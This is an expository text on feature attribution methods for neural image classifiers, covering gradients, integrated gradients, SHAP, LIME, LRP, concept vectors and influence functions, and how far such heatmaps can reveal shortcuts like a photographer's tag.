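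The gradient can be zero for a feature that decided the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. If a network's response to a tag has leveled off in the same way, a gradient heatmap will be dark over the tag.

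Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates a feature's contribution by assuming that the slope stays the same all the way down to zero. It takes no more computation than the gradient alone, and it still gives a score of zero where the output is flat. In the example it gives 5 and 1, the same as LRP's basic rule. These scores add up to the output in any ReLU network without biases, including this one, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that they do so only for linear models.

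SmoothGrad is meant to reduce the speckle in gradient heatmaps. It adds random noise $\varepsilon_k$ to $n$ copies of the input and averages their gradients:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \varepsilon_k)$$

The noise is typically 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). With 20 percent noise in our example, $h_2$ is inactive for about one copy in 80. The slopes for those copies are 1 and 3, so the average slopes are 4.95 and 1.03. The original paper, *SmoothGrad* (2017), conjectures that the speckle comes from erratic gradients but says the sharper maps may have other causes, so a cleaner heatmap is not evidence of a more faithful one.

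Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. An ordinary backward pass blocks the gradient $g_j$ at any ReLU neuron that was inactive in the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks it when it is negative:

$$g_j \leftarrow g_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[a_j > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[g_j > 0]$$

Guided backpropagation in effect follows only the active neurons that support the class. Both hidden neurons support "horse" in the example, so the result is again 5 and 1. If the output were $h_1 - 2h_2$ instead, removing the horse shape would raise the output from 2 to 3, and the ordinary gradient for the horse shape would be −3. Guided backpropagation would ignore $h_2$ and give the horse shape +1, as though it were evidence for the class.

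Grad-CAM is designed for convolutional networks. It takes the activations $A^k_{uv}$ of each channel $k$ at each position $(u, v)$ in a late layer, weights every channel by its average gradient, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad \text{map}_{uv} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of positions. The Grad-CAM map shows which areas of the image contain patterns that raise the class score. The layers it uses are coarse (the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 by 14 positions for a standard input), so a small tag may blur into whatever is next to it. Grad-CAM doesn't apply to the example network, which has no positions.

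### Methods that compare the input with a baseline

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids the flat-region problem by adding up slopes along a path. The operator chooses a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and the computer fades from it to the actual input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt$$

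The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the two outputs. In the flat-region example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the rest, so the feature gets a score of 1, which is the whole output. In practice, approximating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. With a baseline of zero, the horse-and-tag network gives 5 and 1 again, because no neuron switches on or off as the two features move together from the baseline to their actual values.

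The result depends on the baseline. The horse shape scores 0 and the tag 1 if the baseline is an untagged horse, but the horse shape scores 3 and the tag 0 if it is a tag with no horse. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and consider a black image natural for object recognition. But since the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, a black pixel gets a score of zero with a black baseline. If an agency prints its name in black letters, the heatmap can't mark the letters themselves, even if the model relies on them. Other baselines include a blurred copy of the image and an average over many training images.

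Occlusion, or leave-one-out, replaces one feature (or a patch of pixels) with a baseline value and measures the drop in output:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

Occlusion doesn't require access to the weights, but the model has to run once for every feature or patch. Removing the horse shape lowers the output from 6 to 3, and removing the tag lowers it from 6 to 5. The drops of 3 and 1 add up to only 4, because each one is measured while the other feature is still present.

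Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the members of a team. If $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, and there are $d$ features, then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the average amount that feature $i$ adds to the output over every order in which the features could be introduced. The example has two orders. If the horse shape comes first, it adds 5 and the tag then adds 1. If the tag comes first, it adds 3 and the horse shape then adds 3. The averages are 4 for the horse shape and 2 for the tag.

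Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for each of the $2^d$ subsets of its $d$ features, which is generally impractical for more than about 20 features. SHAP covers several ways of calculating or approximating these values. One of them, KernelSHAP, runs the model on a sample of the subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. Practitioners often apply it to a few dozen regions of an image instead of individual pixels.

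LIME also fits a simple model to the network's behaviour on altered inputs. As Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) write it in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $z$ ranges over altered copies of the input, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. The weights of $g$ are the attribution scores. They describe the linear model that best imitates the network near this input.

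LIME's scores depend heavily on what counts as near. Suppose we use the four combinations of horse and tag and no penalty. If all four count equally, LIME gives 4 for the horse and 2 for the tag, the same as Shapley values. As the weight on the empty picture shrinks to zero, the scores approach 3 and 1, the same as occlusion. KernelSHAP is essentially this regression with weights chosen so that the scores are always the Shapley values.

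| Method | What it measures | What it needs | Horse shape | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope at this input | Weights, one backward pass | 5 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | Slope extended down to zero | Weights, one backward pass | 5 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad (20% noise) | Average slope nearby | Weights, many backward passes | 4.95 | 1.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | Slope through supporting neurons only | Weights, altered backward pass | 5 | 1 |
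| Integrated gradients | Slopes added up from a baseline | Weights, baseline, 20 to 300 gradients | 5 | 1 |
| Occlusion | Drop when one feature goes | Baseline, one run per feature | 3 | 1 |
| LIME | Best linear imitation nearby | Many runs, a measure of nearness | 3 to 4 | 1 to 2 |
| Shapley values | Average effect over all orders | Baseline, up to $2^d$ runs | 4 | 2 |

### Why the scores differ

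The methods give different answers because they measure different things, not because any of the arithmetic is wrong. The gradient-based methods extrapolate from the slope at or near the photograph, where $h_2$ is active and the tag suppresses it. Occlusion measures the effect of a removal, and Shapley values average over removals. Occlusion gives the right number for someone who wants to know what will happen if they crop the tag out of this photograph. None of the methods reports the tag's score of 3 without a horse, although that score matters more for shifted data. The Shapley calculation includes it but averages it with the 1.

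When features interact, the network itself may not determine how to divide the credit between them. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input along the whole path, while Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this example, call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

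*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between methods to two sources, interactions between features and the way a method fills in absent features. The second matters a good deal for shortcuts. Most implementations of SHAP substitute values from a baseline or from other examples, but some estimate the likely values of the missing features from the ones that are present. Suppose that a model outputs 1 for a horse and 0 otherwise and ignores tags, but that half of the photographs show horses, and every horse photograph has a tag and no other photograph does. Once the tag is known, the expected output is 1, so estimation gives the tag and the horse shape 0.25 each. An operator could easily take this for a shortcut. Substitution correctly gives the tag zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls substitution the natural choice for debugging, but substitution makes the model process combinations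 of features that may not have appeared in training.

### Concept activation vectors

Heatmaps score pixels, but an operator usually wants to know about a concept such as stripes or a watermark. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method in which the operator defines the concept with example pictures. In some of the paper's experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. The operator runs the examples and a set of random pictures through the network, records the activations in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept examples.

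If $h_k$ is the part of the network that turns this layer's activations $a(x)$ into the score for class $k$, the model's sensitivity to the concept on one picture is

$$S_C(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v_C$$

The quantity $S_C(x)$ is how fast the class score rises as the activations move in the direction of the concept. The TCAV score ("testing with concept activation vectors") is the fraction of pictures in the class for which $S_C(x)$ is positive. Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and accept the concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

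We can do this for the horse-and-tag network with a simpler vector, the difference between the average activations with and without the concept over the four possible pictures. For the tag, this vector is $(3, -0.5)$. The output rises by 1 per unit of $h_1$ and 2 per unit of $h_2$, so its sensitivity to the tag is $3 - 1 = 2$. Its sensitivity to the horse shape is 4. Both sensitivities are positive for every picture, so both concepts have a TCAV score of 1. The score shows that the tag raises the output, but it counts only signs, so it doesn't show that the tag affects the output less than the horse shape does.

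The tag vector also depends on the choice of examples. If every tagged example contained a horse and no untagged example did, the vector would be $(4, 1)$, which mixes the two concepts. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such vectors entangled, and warns that concept vectors can also be inconsistent between layers and depend on where in the image the concept appears. The way the operator calculates the vector can matter too. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) describes an experiment with artificial birds whose relevant parts were known. Vectors from the usual kind of classifier picked up noise and in one case gave a wing the wrong sign, while vectors based on average differences gave it the right one.

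Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) show in *α-TCAV* that the vector stabilizes as the number of examples grows, but the score may not. If a concept has almost no effect, its sensitivity is close to zero and tiny fluctuations change its sign. *α-TCAV* replaces the count of signs with a smooth function, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half.

For finding errors, TCAV has an advantage over heatmaps because it covers a whole class with one number. But it is seriously limited because the operator must already suspect a cue to collect examples of it.

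### Ranking training examples

Influence functions trace an output back to the training data instead of to the input features. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, wanted to know how a model's error on a test example would change if one training example had been missing. Retraining the model once for every training example would be far too slow, so they estimate the effect from the trained model. If $L$ is the loss (the measure of error that training minimises), $\theta$ the trained weights and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, the influence of training example $z$ on test example $z_{\text{test}}$ is

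$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

This is the effect of giving $z$ slightly more weight in training. To estimate the effect of removing $z$ from a set of $n$ examples, we multiply by $-1/n$. The two gradients indicate whether training on the two examples would move the weights in the same direction, and $H^{-1}$ adjusts for how much that change would raise the loss on the rest of the data.

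The derivation assumes that training reached the single best set of weights for a bowl-shaped loss, which isn't true of neural networks. The assumption does hold for a linear classifier of handwritten digits that Koh and Liang trained, and there the estimates for the 500 most influential training images closely matched the results of removing each image and retraining.

If a model classifies a photograph as a ferry because of an agency's tag, the most influential training examples may well be other tagged ferries, but the operator still has to notice that they share the tag. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested whether top-ranked examples have the property responsible for an output. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, to check that the model had learned it from those sentences.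 They then ranked the training data with three approximations of influence functions. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. The paper also cites earlier work on much larger models, in which documents that supported a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30 to 55 percent of cases.

### Disagreement in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They mostly cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign, because they didn't consider the raw numbers comparable between methods.

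The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. On a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On a news classifier, they compared each method's top 11 words, and most pairs had fewer than a tenth of them in the same positions. The gradient tended to agree with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed with each other. This is what the formulas would lead one to expect, as only the methods in the second group multiply by the feature's value. (The example network hides this difference because both of its features equal 1.)

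For images, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored regions or single pixels. The rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored regions, had a correlation of 0.90, while those from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The pixel result probably overstates the disagreement that matters to an operator, who looks for bright patches and doesn't compare the ranks of pixels. Two heatmaps could both mark a tag and still have a low correlation across the rest of the image.

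Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 people from universities and companies which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7 percent of the time when it was an option, and gradient times input 7.0 percent of the time when that was an option. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that the explanation matched intuition better, which makes it plausible but not necessarily faithful. One participant instead took a surprising result as a possible sign of biased data, because gradient times input had highlighted only age and race. Of the 14 participants who said they encountered such disagreements at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

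More recent surveys suggest that this hasn't changed much. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and 53 percent said debugging was one of their goals. Attribution was the most common kind of method, but the respondents named 16 techniques. Their main reasons for choosing a method were that it was easy to use or well documented (53 percent) or that it was popular (47 percent); 29 percent cited rigorous research. 44 percent said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. Even so, 76 percent found the methods at least moderately helpful, although Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond. Of the 15 language-processing experts interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), eight had used SHAP and seven LIME, but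 only four said their methods met their goals.

Some differences between explanations reflect real differences between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models of different types that make the same predictions. Across 20 datasets, 76.8 percent of the pairs differed in at least one of their three most important features. Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, so this isn't necessarily a failure of attribution. An operator who replaces a model therefore can't assume that the old heatmaps apply to the new one.

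Running several methods on one model is a reasonable precaution, because if they conflict, the operator knows not to rely on any single heatmap. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, points out that methods can agree and all be wrong. They can also agree because they do nearly the same calculation, as the five gradient-based methods do in the example network, where all five score the tag at about 1.

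## What mathematics says attribution scores can and cannot show

Disagreement between attribution methods would matter less if a proof or a simple test could rule out the bad ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that replaces a network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the heatmap changes. The weights hold everything the network learned in training, so a heatmap that explains what the network learned should change, but some hardly do.

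### Randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, an image classifier. They randomised its weights in 17 stages, from output to input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. The heatmaps from the gradient and from Grad-CAM changed substantially. Those from guided backpropagation stayed the same even when no trained weights were left. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) later found that a bug in the code had kept these heatmaps identical while the early layers changed. In their own run, the heatmaps still did not depend on the last layer.

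In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Such a network can only guess on new pictures. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit, much as it did for a network trained on the correct labels. The researchers concluded that methods that fail these tests can't help with debugging.

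The heatmaps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation, and their pixels kept roughly the same order when ranked by absolute score. When the ranking included the signs, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. In a linear model with random weights, the gradient is white noise, but the gradient times the input is a noisy copy of the picture. A digit also stands out whatever the weights are, because its zero-valued background stays dark.

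Convolutional layers can also make a heatmap look like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses neither a model nor training data. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neurons around it are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge. The outline of a ferry in a heatmap may therefore reflect edges in the photograph rather than anything the network learned.

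Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that explanations should depend on a model's weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change when those weights are randomized. Several of them had developed LRP, which does badly in such rankings, as does guided backpropagation. They compared the rankings with a test of faithfulness on three image classifiers, in which they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies. The model's confidence fell faster when they chose the patches using either of these two methods than when they used the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients.

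They trace part of this to the way researchers measure change. A common measure is the structural similarity index, which compares corresponding patches of two heatmaps:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{k_1 + 2 m m'}{k_1 + m^2 + m'^2} \cdot \frac{k_2 + 2q}{k_2 + s + s'}$$

Here $m$ and $m'$ are the means of the two patches, $s$ and $s'$ their variances, $q$ the covariance between them, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ small constants. Two unrelated patches of noise have a covariance of about zero, which makes the index very small. A method that returned new random numbers for every pixel would therefore get an excellent score, and noisy gradients get some of the same advantage.

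Randomising a network from the top layer down also leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Strongly active neurons tend to keep their influence too. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of the same size, the less active group makes the larger positive contribution under random weights at most about 3 percent of the time. Some networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so the heatmap should not have changed much either.

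This argument is a good objection to the rankings, but it is a weaker defense of a method whose heatmap stays the same when all the weights are random. Binder and colleagues say the randomization test is still valid as a pass-or-fail check. They also acknowledge that their own faithfulness test has a weakness, because blurring patches produces images unlike those the model was trained on.

Later work has mostly moved towards the pass-or-fail reading. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) treats the choice of task as a confounder in the comparison between trained and random networks, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depend on how researchers draw the random weights. Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One version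 averages each heatmap over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, which made the gradient-based methods look worse. The other measures how much more disordered a heatmap becomes when all the weights are random, instead of comparing heatmaps directly. It ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient, reversing the original result.

The outputs of all ten methods in that study changed at least somewhat, so all of them passed. But the test is easy to pass. In some settings the repaired test ranked the epsilon version of LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad slightly below a baseline that assigned random scores.

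Researchers still use the test. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the structural similarity index because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the result depended heavily on the similarity measure. The paper randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared the heatmaps of a variant called SplitLRP. Their similarity was 0.99 or higher on two measures but about 0.45 to 0.56 on the structural similarity index. A method can also pass the test and still be useless for the task at hand, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out.

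### Why positive-only propagation loses the later layers

A heatmap can change when all the network's weights are randomized but still barely depend on the last few layers, which choose between the classes. Sixt and colleagues proved that heatmaps made with LRP's positive-only rule come to depend very little on these layers as networks get deeper.

Under that rule, each layer's relevance is a matrix $Z_l^+$ multiplied by the relevance of the layer above. The entries of the matrix are the shares that neurons pass down, and none of them is negative. The finished heatmap is therefore

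$$R = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+ \, v$$

where $v$ holds the score of the class that the operator chose to explain. Each column of the product shows where relevance ends up if it starts at one particular neuron at the top. When matrices have no negative entries, each multiplication replaces the columns with positive mixtures of the previous ones, so the columns move closer together. In the limit they all point in the same direction, $c$, and the product has rank one. Multiplying it by any $v$ then gives $c$ times a number, so the choice of class affects only the overall strength of the heatmap, and normalisation removes that.

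The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. The fully connected layers of ordinary networks meet this condition. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because each neuron sees only part of the image.

The small horse-and-tag network shows how fast this can happen. Under the positive-only rule, $h_1$ passes a quarter of its relevance to the horse shape and the rest to the tag, while $h_2$ passes everything to the horse shape. Suppose a deeper network has 20 layers that all divide relevance in these proportions. After one layer, the horse shape has 25 percent of the relevance if it all started at $h_1$, and 100 percent if it all started at $h_2$. After 10 layers the figures are 60 and 54 percent, and after 20 layers they are 57.3 and 57.0 percent. Two classes that depend on entirely different neurons at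 the top would therefore get almost the same heatmap.

With the basic rule, $h_2$ passes 2 to the horse shape and −1 to the tag for each unit of relevance it receives. The gap between the two starting points grows by a factor of 1.75 per layer, and after 20 layers it is more than 70,000 times the relevance that entered at the top. The heatmap still depends on the class, but it consists of huge scores that nearly cancel. This is an extreme version of the speckle that the positive-only rule was meant to remove.

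Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in real networks using 200 photographs. They put two random sets of relevance scores into a late layer, passed both down, and compared their directions. Even in a six-layer network, the median cosine similarity under the positive-only rule was above 0.999999, where 1 means identical directions. On VGG-16, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same for a photograph of both animals.

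| LRP variant | Shares can be negative | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Yes | None |
| Positive-only ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$) | No | Strong, in all networks tested |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ | Yes | Strong |
| Alpha-beta, $\alpha=5$, $\beta=4$ | Yes | Weaker on VGG-16, considerable on ResNet-50 |
| Basic rule in fully connected layers, alpha-beta in convolutional layers | Yes | Begins in the convolutional layers of VGG-16; remains on ResNet-50 |
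| Epsilon and gamma rules | Yes | Not measured; the theorem doesn't apply |

The row for the mixture of rules matters most because this mixture is close to what LRP's developers recommend. On VGG-16, the chosen class can make whole areas of the heatmap brighter or darker, but the fine detail within each area stays the same. Fully connected layers help the heatmap depend on the class, and ResNet-50 has few of them. Montavon's recipe instead uses the gamma rule in the lower layers, which may do better. In the horse-and-tag example, the gamma rule converges only when $\gamma$ is above 1.5, and the recipe sets it to 0.25.

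Methods that use ordinary gradients or only alter the input avoid this problem. DeepLIFT also avoids it. It compares a network's activations with those for a reference input, and lets positive and negative contributions affect each other as it works backward through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

The lost information matters to an operator looking for shortcuts, because a converged heatmap can highlight a photographer's tag whether or not the later layers use it as evidence for "horse". Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed this defect because the standard test photographs mostly contain one object, so a heatmap that marks the object looks right for the correct class. They add that the defect may be harmless in some tasks, such as detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, where local features are the evidence.

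The rank-one theorem can't explain why guided backpropagation also fails randomisation tests, because that method's matrices contain negative entries. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue that guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP both fail because they discard terms that point away from the current activations, which pulls the result towards the input. They prove that in a network with one wide hidden layer of random weights, the heatmap approaches the input image. Random weights leave this mechanism intact, but cutting connections damages it. In their experiments, the heatmaps lost much of their content when a fully connected layer kept only 0.25 percent of its inputs.

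So these heatmaps do depend on the upper layers in some circumstances. Zheng and colleagues conclude that they show the input information that reaches a decision and should not be read as scores. This makes the heatmaps easier to interpret, but it doesn't give an operator what debugging requires. To find out whether a tag favours "horse" over "cat", the operator has to compare two classes in an intact network. Zheng and colleagues' account also explains why such heatmaps do well in tests where researchers cover the pixels that are brightest in the heatmap. These pixels feed many active neurons, so covering them disrupts the output whether or not the heatmap is specific to the class.

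### What complete and linear scores leave open

Integrated gradients and SHAP are not subject to rank-one convergence, and they have properties that users often take as guarantees. They are complete, meaning their scores add up to the change in output from a baseline (or from the average output over several baselines). They are also linear, which means that if a model adds together separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

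Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that these two properties leave a user unable to draw some basic conclusions from the scores alone. Suppose a user applies some rule to the scores to decide whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output, or whether the output responds to the feature at all near this input. If the possible models include functions that bend enough, as neural networks can, no such rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. In the worst case, a rule that reliably detects one of these behaviours will flag models without it just as often.

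The reason is visible in a model with one feature. Let $t$ be the strength of a tag, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully printed), and take a baseline without a tag. Completeness forces the tag's score to equal the output at $t=1$ minus the output at $t=0$, so the score is blind to everything in between. Here are four small ReLU networks:

| Output as a function of $t$ | Tag's score at $t=1$ | Output at $t=1$ | Output at $t=0.9$ |
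|---|---|---|---|
| $3t$ | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| $9t - 12\,\text{ReLU}(t-0.5)$ | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| $6t - 6\,\text{ReLU}(t-0.5)$ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $6t - 12\,\text{ReLU}(t-0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The tag has a score of 3 in each of the first three networks, but slightly fading the tag lowers the output of the first, raises that of the second and leaves that of the third unchanged. In the fourth network the tag has a score of 0, yet fading it changes the output. The same problem occurs in larger models because, by linearity, adding any function of the other features to these networks leaves the tag's score unchanged.

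The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete. The gradient gives the right local slopes here (3, −3, 0 and −6), but they don't show what would happen if someone removed the tag. Whether the theorem covers LRP depends on the propagation rule. The basic rule isn't complete either when the network has biases. In this example, it gives the same slopes as the gradient, while the positive-only rule gives the same scores as integrated gradients.

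Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define what they want to know, then test it directly by running the model on altered inputs. For example, an operator who wants to know whether fading the tag matters can fade it and rerun the model. The researchers show that repeated runs of the model can answer such questions better than more elaborate attribution methods.

This is sensible advice once an operator suspects the tag. It is less helpful for finding a cue that nobody has thought of, since a photograph has many thousands of pixels and far more combinations of them. An attribution score might still help an operator decide what to test first. The theorem doesn't rule that out, because it concerns the worst case over a large class of models. Completeness also still ensures that, in all four networks, the score correctly gives the effect of removing the tag entirely. This can fail when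 several features interact. In the horse-and-tag network, the tag has a Shapley value of 2, but removing it lowers the output by only 1.

### Suppressor variables

The scores in the examples so far omit something about the model. *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) describes a problem that remains even when the model is linear and every weight is known.

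Suppose that one sensor records a signal plus some noise and another records only the same noise:

$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}$$

Suppose $x_1$ is the signal plus noise and $x_2$ is the noise alone. If the noise is independent of the signal, $x_2$ by itself carries no information about the signal, but the best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers the signal exactly. A feature like $x_2$ is called a suppressor variable. When the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and the output is 1. Multiplying each input by its weight gives scores of +4 for $x_1$ and −3 for $x_2$. Gradient times input and LRP's basic rule give these same scores, as do integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values with a baseline of zero.

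The positive-only rule gives $x_2$ a score of 0 here, but only by luck. If the noise were −3, the contributions would be −2 from $x_1$ and +3 from $x_2$, and the rule would assign the whole output to the suppressor.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, explain why this matters for finding shortcuts. A translucent watermark that overlaps an animal could be a suppressor, because a good model might use the watermark's pattern to subtract it from the picture. The watermark would then get a high score despite having no association with the label, and an operator who took it for a spurious cue would be wrong about the model. Clark and colleagues therefore agree with Wilming and colleagues (2022) that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, a condition that common attribution methods violate.

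LRP's developers start from a different requirement, that an explanation "must identify and highlight the features actually used by the model" (Samek and colleagues). For a linear model, they define a feature's contribution as its weight times its value. By that standard, the scores +4 and −3 are correct. The model uses $x_2$, since setting it to zero changes the output from 1 to 4, and a score of zero would hide this effect. The suppressor is also informative once $x_1$ is known, so Wilming and colleagues' condition depends on considering each feature alone.

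Much of the dispute is about what "important" should mean. The scores correctly describe the function $x_1 - x_2$, but Samek and colleagues also want a negative score to mark a feature that contradicts the decision. The −3 doesn't do this, because a large $x_2$ shows how much noise to subtract from $x_1$ and isn't evidence against a signal. Clark and colleagues accept that highlighting suppressors could reflect what a model has learned, but they object that it doesn't help with quality assurance. Their experiment with planted watermarks also raises the possibility that heatmaps mark watermarks mainly because they are conspicuous.

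Suppose the noise has nine times the variance of the signal. If an operator deletes $x_2$ and retrains, the new model can explain only 10 percent of the variation in the signal, whereas the old one explained all of it. But relying on a suppressor such as $x_2$ is also risky. If the second sensor is moved and starts to pick up unrelated noise of the same size, $x_1 - x_2$ has twice the error variance of $x_1$ alone. In that case, the negative score of $x_2$ would have pointed to a real weakness in the model.

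A method that looks only at the model and one input cannot, in general, tell a suppressor from a spurious cue. The function $x_1 - x_2$ and the input (4, 3) are the same whichever kind of data produced the model, so the scores must be the same too. Telling the two apart requires information from the data, so Haufe and colleagues multiply a linear model's weights by the covariance of the features. In this example the result is proportional to 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, which correctly shows where the signal appears but no longer shows which features the model uses.

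PatternAttribution applies a similar correction layer by layer in neural networks. Sixt and colleagues found that it also converged towards a heatmap that ignores the later layers, though more slowly than the positive-only rule. They did not prove that it must converge. An operator who finds a bright watermark has a simpler option, which is to count how often it appears with each label, then test the model on pictures where that association is absent.

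### From possible errors to likely ones

These results limit what an operator can infer from scores alone, but they don't show how often such inferences are wrong. A network can respond to a fainter tag by raising its score, and training might produce such networks often or almost never. The suppressor example shows that a high score can't establish an association with the label, but it doesn't show how many of the watermarks in real heatmaps are suppressors.

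The rank-one result comes closest to practice because Sixt and colleagues also measured convergence in standard networks. But even they didn't count how often convergence led someone to the wrong diagnosis, which depends on which models people train, which pictures they inspect and what they conclude from the heatmaps. To estimate how often integrated gradients would mislead someone about a tag, for instance, researchers need models whose reliance on the tag they already know.

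## Faults found by auditing trained models

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary trained model relies on, so an auditor has to spot something odd in its heatmaps and then find out whether it affects the model's answers. A bright patch alone doesn't show that it does, so the second step requires an intervention, such as removing the suspected cue, or adding it to pictures where it doesn't belong, and running the model again. Published audits differ a good deal in how thorough this second step was.

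### The tag on the horse photographs

Researchers used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes, as a benchmark for years. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to compare a Fisher-vector classifier with a convolutional network that had first been trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that isn't a neural network, measures edge patterns all over a picture, compares them with 256 typical patterns, and passes a summary to a linear model. The two classifiers did almost equally well on horses. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures of a class above all others, was 80.5 percent for the Fisher-vector classifier and 81.6 percent for the network.

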